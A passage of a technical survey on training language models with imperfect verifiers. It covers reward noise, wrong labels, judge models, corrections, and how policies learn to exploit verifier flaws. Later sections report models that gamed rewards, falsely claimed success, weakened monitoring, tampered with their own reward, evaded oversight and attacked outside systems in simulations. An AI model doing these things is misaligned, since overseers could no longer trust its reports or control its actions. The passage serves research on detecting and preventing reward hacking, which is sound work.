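Some policies tolerate much more noise than Rad and colleagues' results suggest. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025), who trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Although $J$ was only 0.2, accuracy on 500 MATH problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for correct rewards. Because the starting score was so low, the model probably also had to learn the expected answer format, which noisy rewards may be enough to teach. Qwen learned nothing when 50% of the rewards were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

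Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 374 short Python problems from MBPP. The reward was the share of tests passed, with a penalty for leaving out the code block. Each time a problem came up, they randomly decided, with a chosen probability, whether to reverse the test results of all the responses in the group.

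The score on 90 held-out problems rose from 48.7% to 89.0% with correct rewards. With rewards reversed in up to 20% of groups, the final score stayed within 1 point of 89.0%. It was 2 points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. Because the runs varied, the true loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points. The researchers left the penalty for missing code blocks unchanged, so the policy had a reliable incentive to use the right format.

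Reversing the results for whole groups did less harm than reversing them for single responses. The next table gives final scores with 10% of results reversed. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs.

| What the researchers reversed together | Qwen3, 8 billion | GLM4, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Every result in the group | 88.3% | 89.5% |
| One test's results across the group | 88.1% | 86.9% |
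| Every result for one response | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| One test result for one response | 85.2% | 86.4% |

Reversing every reward in a group flips the sign of each advantage without changing its size. If this happens to a share $p$ of groups, the average update is $1-2p$ times the correct one. When all eight responses in a group are correct, reversing every reward leaves the rewards equal and causes no update, but reversing only one heavily penalises a correct response. Noise in single responses therefore creates false signals in groups that should have none. This is especially common when a policy solves almost all or almost none of its problems.

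### Similar noise with large losses

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (*Noise-corrected GRPO*, 2025) reversed verdicts on single responses and found much larger losses. They mostly used Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The largest loss was for Llama-3.2-1B on grade-school problems, where accuracy was 30.7 points lower than with correct rewards. The table shows this result alongside the other experiments.

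| Experiment | Noise | J | Correct rewards | Noisy rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 40% of questions | 0.2 | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, MBPP | 30% of groups | 0.4 | 89.0% | 87.0% |
| Rad and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B, Python | Single responses, 20% false positives, 10% false negatives | 0.7 | 20.8% | 18.6% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | Single responses, 30% false positives, 40% false negatives | 0.3 | 52.8% | 52.6% |
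| El Mansouri and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, MATH | The same | 0.3 | 52.2% | 24.9% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B, grade-school problems | Single responses, 40% false positives, 50% false negatives | 0.1 | 65.7% | 35.0% |

A loss of a given size matters more when correct rewards produce a smaller improvement. The 2.2 points lost in Rad and colleagues' study are more than a quarter of the improvement from correct rewards, while the 2 points lost in Plesner and colleagues' study are about a twentieth.

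Part of the disagreement comes from the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. El Mansouri and colleagues used one, and Rad and colleagues did not. Without division by the standard deviation, the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the original odds of a correct response by $e^{J/\beta}$. If a perfect verifier would multiply the odds by 16, a model that starts at 20% correct would reach 80%. With $J=0.5$, the odds rise only fourfold and the model stops at 50%, however long training lasts. Noise therefore lowers the final accuracy with a fixed penalty, but mainly delays learning without one.

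The main experiments also omitted GRPO's clipping, and Gupta and Joshi report that restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. Neither difference explains why, with the same method and error rates, Qwen3-4B lost 27 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost almost none. The choice of model, or chance, evidently matters as much as the noise level.

### Labels that repeat the model's own mistakes

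A wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time, so its errors aren't random in the same way. Zhu and Kang replaced true answers with wrong ones that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced, after removing any that turned out to be correct, and then trained the same model on these labels. Compared with training on true answers, average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the labels were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all of them were.

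When every label was wrong, training did no better than rewarding every response that contained a boxed answer. The training reward was 149% higher than with true answers, because the wrong labels were answers the model already tended to give. With several attempts per problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than it had before training.

At low noise, these results are closer to Plesner and colleagues' than the papers' titles suggest. Randomly reversing 10% of verdicts also lowers scores by at most a few points. At high noise, wrong labels can be less harmful than random reversals. For example, if half the labels are wrong and a fifth of the policy's wrong responses match the wrong label, the verifier rejects half of the correct responses and accepts a tenth of the wrong ones, so $J$ averages 0.4. Randomly reversing half of all verdicts would give a $J$ of 0.

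However, the average doesn't show the lasting effect of wrong labels. If a question's label is wrong, no correct response passes, so $J$ for that question is −0.2 and training pushes the model towards the same wrong answer every time. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the errors could cancel because a problem with reversed rewards on one occasion usually had correct rewards on the next.

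The effect again depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used each model's most frequent wrong answer as the label and found that Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost every label was corrupted. Llama models earned high training rewards but did worse on new problems. The paper used its own verifier to identify wrong answers, so some of these labels may have been correct, a flaw Zhu and Kang found in earlier work.

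### Cheap judges for rubrics

A judging model's errors are not random either, and its overall accuracy only weakly predicts how well it will train a policy. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. An 81% accurate judge with equal false positive and false negative rates would have a $J$ of 0.62, which should be more than enough if its errors were random.

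*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judges as sources of rubric rewards for medical, legal and financial questions. The team trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters and had three frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, grade the results. They measured each judge's agreement with these frontier models by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

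Judges with higher agreement did not always produce better policies. On difficult HealthBench questions, Gemma 4 26B had an F1 of 0.76 as a judge and trained one of the best policies. Qwen3-8B, judging its own training, also had an F1 of about 0.76, but the resulting policy scored below the untrained model. LFM2 24B, with an F1 of 0.54, gave weak results and made the smallest policy much worse than before training.

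Gemma 4 26B cost about $0.45 to grade 1,000 HealthBench responses, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6 at the settings used for final grading. Across the three subjects, policies trained with Gemma scored 1 point lower on average than those trained with the best judge for each test. Choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy gave an average gap of 2.7 points, and a gap of 6.2 points on the full set of medical questions.

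The result supports trying an inexpensive judge, but it doesn't show that one would work as well as a frontier judge, because the researchers never trained a policy with one of the three graders. They also picked Gemma after seeing the training results and didn't repeat runs in a way that would separate the judge's effect from chance.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a designer knows $a$ and $b$, it's possible to adjust the rewards so that their averages are right. The backward correction replaces the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

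$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-a}{1-a-b}$$

With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$, an accepted response gets a reward of 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 ≈ −0.14. Correct responses then average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, as they would with a perfect verifier.

Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction because its advantages don't depend on the size of the two rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore used Dr. GRPO, or divided by an estimate of the standard deviation that correct rewards would have had. On grade-school problems, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 62.2% to 68.3% when $J$ was 0.3. Training with correct rewards gave 74.3%.

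With one pair of error rates for all questions, the correction in Dr. GRPO only multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. Leaving the rewards uncorrected and multiplying the KL penalty by $J$ would produce the same policy, so some of the gain may come from a weaker penalty. In one case, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with corrected noisy rewards and 65.7% with correct ones. Removing the effect of noise can't explain why the corrected run beat the noise-free one. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, but the difference could also be due to chance or a poorly tuned noise-free run.

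The error rates of real verifiers have to be estimated. El Mansouri and colleagues did this by setting aside 20% of the training problems and altering half of their correct answers. One reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2% of the altered answers and rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. Correcting for these rates raised Llama-3.2-1B's score from 52.5% to 59.2%. A code reward model with a false positive rate of 53% left less signal to recover, and the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points. Altered answers may be easier to reject than a policy's own mistakes, which would make the estimated false positive rate too low.

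Cai and colleagues (2025) proposed a forward correction that needs only the false negative rate, $b$. This can be enough because rewarding accepted responses with $b$ and rejected ones with $-(1-b)$ makes correct responses average 0 and wrong ones average $-J$, whatever the false positive rate $a$ is. According to Gupta and Joshi, the method estimates $b$ during training by sending about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small judging model. When the checker's false negatives depended on format, the corrected policy scored 31.2, against 20.4 without correction. With real verifiers, Cai and colleagues' two corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule-based reward.

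These methods fail when error rates differ greatly between questions. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rate for a dataset with half its labels wrong, and it did no better overall than ordinary GRPO. On the faulty database queries in BIRD, it made one model significantly worse. The correction applies a single average rate to every question, so training still favors the wrong answer when the answer key is wrong, and rewards are adjusted needlessly when the key is right.

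### Random rewards that raised scores

Shao and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on 500 MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, even though $J$ is 0 for a random reward and the policy should learn nothing from it. Gupta and Joshi recount that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

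Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which limits the relative change in each token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024, while one with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching its limit. Random updates can therefore favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in the style of code, which works well for it on mathematics problems.

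A rival explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH problem, it could reconstruct the remaining text for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced clear gains on these problems, while random and incorrect rewards produced no gains or only small, unstable ones. This is good evidence that memorised problems contributed to the original result, although the new problems are also of a different kind from those in MATH.

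Other experiments suggest that memorisation isn't the whole explanation. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), random rewards improved a Qwen and a Llama model on two kinds of logic task that suited them, but helped neither on harder ones. The researchers conclude that the match between model and task matters more than contamination alone. Chen and colleagues (2026) also found gains in models outside the Qwen family, and calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to explain them. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the cause remains unsettled.

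A higher benchmark score doesn't prove that a verifier works. Suppose a new verifier raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH by 25 points. Correct rewards raise it by 29.1 points and random rewards by 21.4, so the verifier's verdicts may account for only 3.6 of the 25 points. A designer can check this by running the same training with random rewards and with a reward for format alone, then repeating the comparison on another model family and on problems written after the models' training data was collected.

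## When does a model learn to exploit its verifier?

A policy can learn to exploit a verifier's errors when they follow a pattern, because it can learn to produce whatever triggers them, whereas random errors have no consistent trigger to learn.

The best-known example comes from a boat-racing game, not a language model. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, where the aim is to finish the course quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing skill. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

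### Which rewards can a policy hack?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that switching from the first to the second raises the average proxy reward and lowers the average intended reward:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{intended}}(\pi') < J_{\text{intended}}(\pi)$$

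One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the latter. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, this reversal can't happen. To raise its proxy reward, the robot has to clean at least one more of those two rooms, which gains the owner at least 1 point, while neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1 point.

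Reversals are much harder to rule out for a language model than for this robot, because the model samples its responses at random while the robot always cleans the same rooms. Suppose a question has three possible responses: a correct one that the verifier accepts, a wrong one that it also accepts, and a wrong one that it rejects. If a policy goes from 50% correct and 50% rejected to 40% correct, 30% wrongly accepted and 30% rejected, its average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while its accuracy falls from 50% to 40%.

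Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a policy can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the intended reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same average. This is because a policy's average reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation. When two such functions increase in different directions, some small change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other.

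Random errors meet this strict condition as long as correct responses earn more on average than wrong ones (a positive $J$), because a more accurate policy then always earns more. A verifier that reverses 30% of its verdicts at random is therefore unhackable by this definition, but consistently accepting even a single wrong response makes a verifier hackable.

Under the theorem, almost every real verifier is hackable, so a designer can't use it to predict which ones will cause trouble. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by the result of training. Reward hacking has occurred if the proxy and the true reward are correlated under a base policy, but the trained policy earns less true reward than that base policy.

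### How reward can rise while correctness falls

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied over-optimisation of learned reward models in 2022, using a second learned model as the true reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) cites this work as evidence that the loss of true reward grows with stronger optimisation, and gives a condition for the same kind of loss in RLVR.

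They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response. Let $p$ be the share of all responses that it accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The average reward is then $p$ and the accuracy is $p(1-q)$. As the reward rises, accuracy falls whenever

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots stand for rates of change. The left side is the accuracy lost because more of the accepted responses are wrong, and the right side is the accuracy gained because the verifier accepts more responses.

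Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of responses and a fraction $q = 0.2$ of those are wrong, so accuracy is 40%. If acceptance rises by 1 percentage point per step, accuracy gains 0.8 points per step. A rise in $q$ of 1.6 points per step would cancel that gain. If $q$ rose any faster, accuracy would fall while the reward kept increasing.

Moya and colleagues identify two influences on whether $q$ rises. First, when the verifier accepts wrong responses, training reinforces them in proportion to how common they are. Second, because all responses depend on the same parameters, an update that favours correct responses over rejected ones can also make the accepted wrong ones more or less likely.

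In the simplest case, there is one question with one response of each kind, and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. The formula then implies that $q$ rises only if it is already above one half. With shared parameters, the threshold can be lower. In a small simulated problem, accuracy improved when $q$ started at 10%, rose and then fell when $q$ started at 30%, and fell throughout when $q$ started at 50%.

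They also tested a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on replacing the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt included a hint in which those two were right and the earlier ones were wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test questions, but only 2.2% of all responses were correct. The researchers had first fine-tuned the model on examples that included as many hacks as correct responses, so the experiment shows how far hacking can go once a policy has learned the hack, but not how likely a policy is to discover one.

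A developer who saw only the rewards would think this run had succeeded, and Moya and colleagues prove that more data from the same verifier wouldn't help. Two tasks can have the same prompts, responses and verdicts even if every accepted response is correct in one task and some are wrong in the other. Training proceeds identically on both and produces identical records, including every probability and gradient, so no monitor can use these records to tell which task is which. For the same reason, no method that uses only the verdicts can guarantee to reduce the wrong responses without also reducing the correct ones.

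The proof allows any accepted response to be right or wrong. In practice, a person who reads the responses, or a monitoring model that knows some mathematics, can use outside knowledge to catch many errors. Even limited checks can be enough. When the researchers revealed the true verdict on about a quarter of the accepted responses and used those verdicts to correct the updates, the digit model's accuracy reached 95.2%.

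### Two words with different effects

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues deliberately planted errors in a verifier. The task was to add and subtract numbers with several decimal places, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because answers could always be checked exactly, the researchers could track both the proxy reward and the true accuracy throughout training. The table shows accuracy on 500 new questions.

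| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | OLMo3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects responses that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
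| Accepts any response that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With "Certainly", the policy learned to start with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Once nearly all its responses contained the word, they all got the same reward, so GRPO had no further training signal and accuracy levelled off. With "python", the policy wrote code and then made up the code's output. Training reinforced this habit until the policy almost never gave a correct answer. By the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, with the untrained model as the base policy, only the "python" runs count as reward hacking, because every other run ended above the untrained model.

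The model may have learned less in the plateau runs than the table suggests, because some of the improvement may come from the policy becoming less random. The untrained Qwen model already answered 53.3% of the questions correctly when the researchers sampled from it with less randomness.

### Frequency and advantage

To explain why the two words had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues measure a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to responses containing the trigger. In a group of eight responses with two correct, a perfect verifier would give each correct response an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If four responses contain the trigger, including both correct ones, the trigger's conditional advantage is (2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58)/4 ≈ +0.58. If all four are wrong, it is −0.58.

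The researchers then trained OLMo3 in 51 separate runs, each with a different three-word phrase. The verifier accepted any response that contained that run's phrase. The table shows one example of each kind.

| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
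| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau whether they were common or rare. Correct responses tend to contain them, so training on correct answers makes them more frequent until the verifier accepts nearly everything. The phrase "reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about as strongly associated with wrong answers as "reason step by", but it was rarer, and training on correct answers made it disappear before the policy could exploit it.

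A verifier's error rate before training would have predicted these results poorly. Accepting responses that contain "let me verify" causes more false positives at the start than accepting those that contain "add the first", because more responses contain it and fewer of them are correct, yet it did much less harm. In the earlier table, a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by only 3.4 points.

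The policy also matters, because a verifier that is disastrous for one model can be safe for another. When Egashira and colleagues started from a Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions, the model never wrote "python", so the flaw had no effect.

They also made "python" earn the reward only some of the time. When it did so 80% of the time, neither model's training fully collapsed, though Qwen's began to collapse and then started to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the word, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

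The average rewards explain this last result better than a conditional advantage that was too low, which is Gupta and Joshi's explanation. Conditional advantage depends only on the true verdicts, so it doesn't change with how often the trigger is rewarded. If responses containing "python" are almost never correct, their average reward is about 0.5 when the trigger is rewarded half the time. Doing the arithmetic averages only about 0.2 at first, but it becomes the better choice once the policy gets more than half the answers right. When the trigger is rewarded 80% of the time, the arithmetic has to be right more than 80% of the time, which Qwen can achieve only late in training. If the trigger is always rewarded, correct arithmetic can never get a higher reward.

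A verifier with a lower initial false positive rate can also lead to worse results. A verifier that accepts answers on either side of the correct value produces a plateau. Halving the accepted range, by allowing only answers above the correct value or only those below it, lowered the initial false positive rate but led to worse results, especially for OLMo3. This was probably because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate every time.

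Systematic false negatives were much less harmful. In one test, the verifier rejected every response in English, so it initially rejected almost all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the arithmetic. OLMo3 kept writing in English but inserted repeated words that confused the language detector. Both runs were slower than normal training, but neither collapsed.

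These experiments used one arithmetic task and triggers chosen by the researchers, but similar effects occur with real rewards. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a reward model that OpenAI trained to favour a "nerdy" personality. It happened to score responses higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with this reward mentioned them more often, and OpenAI used their responses to fine-tune later models, which strengthened the habit. Like "Certainly", a mention of goblins was a trigger that a model could add to an otherwise good answer.

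Chance can determine whether a policy finds a trigger. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the policy could overwrite its own test harness, but only two of eight runs learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone.

### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

A policy can also exploit a verifier whose check is correct but covers only part of what the designer wanted. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains, their cars and the direction each train travels. The model has to write a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier only tests whether the rule gives the right direction for each train in the puzzle, so a response that lists the eastbound trains by name also passes.

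To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars and run the same response again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names doesn't. A shortcut is a response that passes the original check and fails after the renaming. The table shows results for a selection of models on the 250 hardest puzzles.

| Model | Genuine solutions | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
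| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0 |

Shortcuts were more common on harder puzzles, with 458 in the harder half of the benchmark and 40 in the easier half across all the models. GPT-5 mini used more shortcuts when it reasoned for longer, but also found many more genuine rules. Some responses worded the list as a rule, for example by saying that a train goes east if it has one of several named cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that this reflects pressure to conceal the shortcut, but they couldn't see the models' reasoning, and the model may just have been following the instruction to write a rule.

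No model without RLVR used a shortcut, and the researchers conclude that the behaviour is specific to RLVR. Their table supports a weaker claim, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained its models, so the researchers had to presume which ones had RLVR. Two OLMo models that certainly had RLVR never used shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had more reinforcement learning than OLMo-3, used 13 shortcuts across all difficulty levels.

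Their training experiment is better evidence that the verifier is the cause, because they trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model twice and changed only the verifier. With the original verifier, the reward and the score after renaming rose together for about 250 steps. The reward then kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. When the reward used the renamed puzzles, no gap appeared. Each verifier had only one run, but such a large and steadily growing gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

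### Seven flawed verifiers and one exact one

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) compares more kinds of flaw on a single task. The model sees a request to use a software tool and a program's decision to allow or block it, and has to explain which features of the request determined the decision. The ten features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a computer to find every minimal set of features that guarantees the decision. An exact verifier can therefore score each explanation, giving less credit to those that miss a real reason or cite irrelevant features.

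The researchers weakened this verifier in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with each version for 150 steps. Before training, they measured each verifier's selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. The model's true score was 0.731 before training. Where the last column has two numbers, they come from separate runs.

| Verifier used in training | Selection error | Final true score |
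|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Ignores extra features if the cited ones guarantee the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only that the real reasons are included | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Confuses features of the same type | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
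| Uses an outdated program with one rule missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The first two flawed verifiers in the table don't penalise irrelevant features, and the policy learned to pad its explanations with them. A typical response late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. In one run, the first of these verifiers gave the trained policy an average score of 0.940 on new requests, while the true score was 0.667.

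The verifier that checked only the decision failed differently, because the model almost always stated the decision correctly. As a result, 137 of the 150 steps had equal rewards and gave the model nothing to learn from. The outdated program gave many explanations the wrong score but usually ranked them correctly, and the policies trained with it did as well as those trained with the exact verifier. The judging model also did little harm, unlike the judges that accepted near-empty responses, but only one run used it.

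Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that verifiers that score too generously do more damage than those that score too harshly, but this is true only relative to the selection error. In absolute terms, the noisiest verifier, which was too harsh on average, did about as much damage as the ones the policy hacked. A developer would notice the problem more easily with the noisy verifier, because it gave low scores while the hacked ones gave nearly perfect ones.

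In the first set of runs, the policy trained with the verifier that ignored extra features scored about 0.22 points lower than with exact rewards. In ten runs with different software and models, the gap was between 0.02 and 0.10, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. Giving a Phi model more supervised training beforehand raised its starting score from 0.672 to 0.764 and widened the gap with the same verifier from 0.017 to 0.087. A more capable policy may therefore be better at exploiting the same flaw.

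### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

All of these policies learned a trick for one task. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a study of whether a model that learns to cheat in training also behaves worse elsewhere. They gave a model information about reward hacks, either in documents or in its prompt, and then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training.

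The model learned to hack the rewards and also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded. Rogero reports large increases in deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in ordinary conversations but not in more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable worked better. Hacking no longer broke the model's instructions, and learning to hack led to much less of the other misbehaviour. Rogero notes that nobody understands well why this works and that the method has gaps.

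Because the researchers supplied the information about hacks, the study can't show how often a model would find them unaided. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found some of the same effect in open models and environments. One of its most misaligned models was a 7-billion-parameter OLMo that had learned about the hacks from documents. The most extreme single examples of misbehaviour came from runs that put the information in the prompt, but some of the runs with documents had higher overall rates.

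In August 2026, Anthropic used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a model the size of its Opus models on 80 production environments that the company knew were hackable. It wanted to approximate a training run with no serious effort to prevent or detect hacking.

Besides passing faulty tests, the resulting model broke out of its test environment in simulated security exercises and attacked other organisations' systems in search of an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward, and it repeatedly tried to evade monitoring so it could cheat. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks in the same simulations.

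The misbehaviour was narrower than in the 2025 study. When a test had no obvious grader, or no forbidden way to raise the score, the model seemed to behave as intended. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue rewards beyond the task. This narrowness also makes the problem hard to detect, because ordinary behavioural tests often have no obvious grader to cheat.

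The experiment used environments chosen for their flaws, so it doesn't show how much hacking an ordinary training run would cause. The attacks also took place in simulations. Anthropic's researchers tentatively concluded that reward hacking plausibly contributed to real incidents in which AI models attacked outside systems during tests. In a separate assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. It also acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe.

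OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for a model that forms an estimate of what its grader rewards and acts on it. A policy that has only learned the trick of opening with "Certainly" may have no representation of why the word is rewarded, and would probably keep using it if the grader changed, whereas a reward-seeking model would adapt to the new grader. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 model conflicting information about what people wanted and what the grader would reward. The model strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and did so more as training progressed.

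### How often do models cheat?

The rates Rogero collects are often high, but most come from tests that make cheating possible and from models that newer ones have replaced. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one programming benchmark. In June the software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. According to that review, Opus had found a known solution instead of working one out in 63% of the successful attempts. Cheating also occurs in ordinary use. Transluce, a research organisation, examined real coding sessions and found that models falsely claimed success and weakened monitoring or review at high rates. In nearly 2% of the sessions, the behaviour was flagrant or highly consequential.

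Asking a model not to cheat may make little difference. In a 2025 test by METR, a model cheated in 80% of attempts, both with the original prompt and with an added instruction not to cheat. With an instruction to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, it cheated in 95%.

The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, found a similar pattern, with Claude as the exception. *SpecBench*, which uses longer programming tasks, found that more capable models cheat less. These results may differ partly because of how hard the tasks are for each model. Cheating is less useful to a strong model on a task it can solve, and Rogero notes that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may start when the tasks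 get harder. GPT-5 mini fits this pattern in the train puzzles. At high reasoning effort, it used 1 shortcut across the 500 easier puzzles and 82 across the 500 harder ones.

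## How can a verifier be tested and repaired?

Developers can't test a verifier until they have decided which responses it should accept. Suppose a response to the prime-number question ends with "that makes 77, but I should double-check". The number is correct, but it isn't given as a final answer. The verifier should reject this response if the task is to state a final answer, but accept it if the task is only to find the number. Developers can decide such cases in advance by writing a task contract, which lists the forms a correct answer may take, the tolerance for numbers and, for agents, everything that must stay unchanged.

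Contracts for agents often leave out side effects. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) tests the verifiers of two agent benchmarks by making extra edits and checking whether the verifiers still accept the result. It cites a report that a WorkArena verifier for deleting a record would accept an agent that also deleted unrelated records. It also cites a study in which true capability fell by 7 points when half of the training verifiers were too permissive.

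### Searching for wrong answers that pass

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tests verifiers by fuzzing, a way of finding software bugs by giving a program many unusual inputs. Ray looked mainly for wrong answers that pass, whereas meaning-preserving rewrites mainly reveal correct answers that a verifier rejects. A program generated responses with known faults, such as two contradictory answers or a function that only handles the visible tests. Ray then ran each response through a lenient verifier with planted bugs and through a strict one. A developer can inspect each response that only the lenient verifier accepts.

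Over ten runs, the lenient verifiers accepted 83.2% of the wrong mathematics answers, 86.9% of the wrong tool calls (written in JSON, a structured text format) and 55.7% of the wrong programs. The strict verifiers accepted none of them. The table shows how the acceptance rate fell as Ray added checks one at a time.

| Task | Share of wrong responses accepted after each change |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Takes the first number, 83.3%; requires a marked final answer, 23.3%; rejects contradictory answers, 23.3%; tightens the tolerance, 0% |
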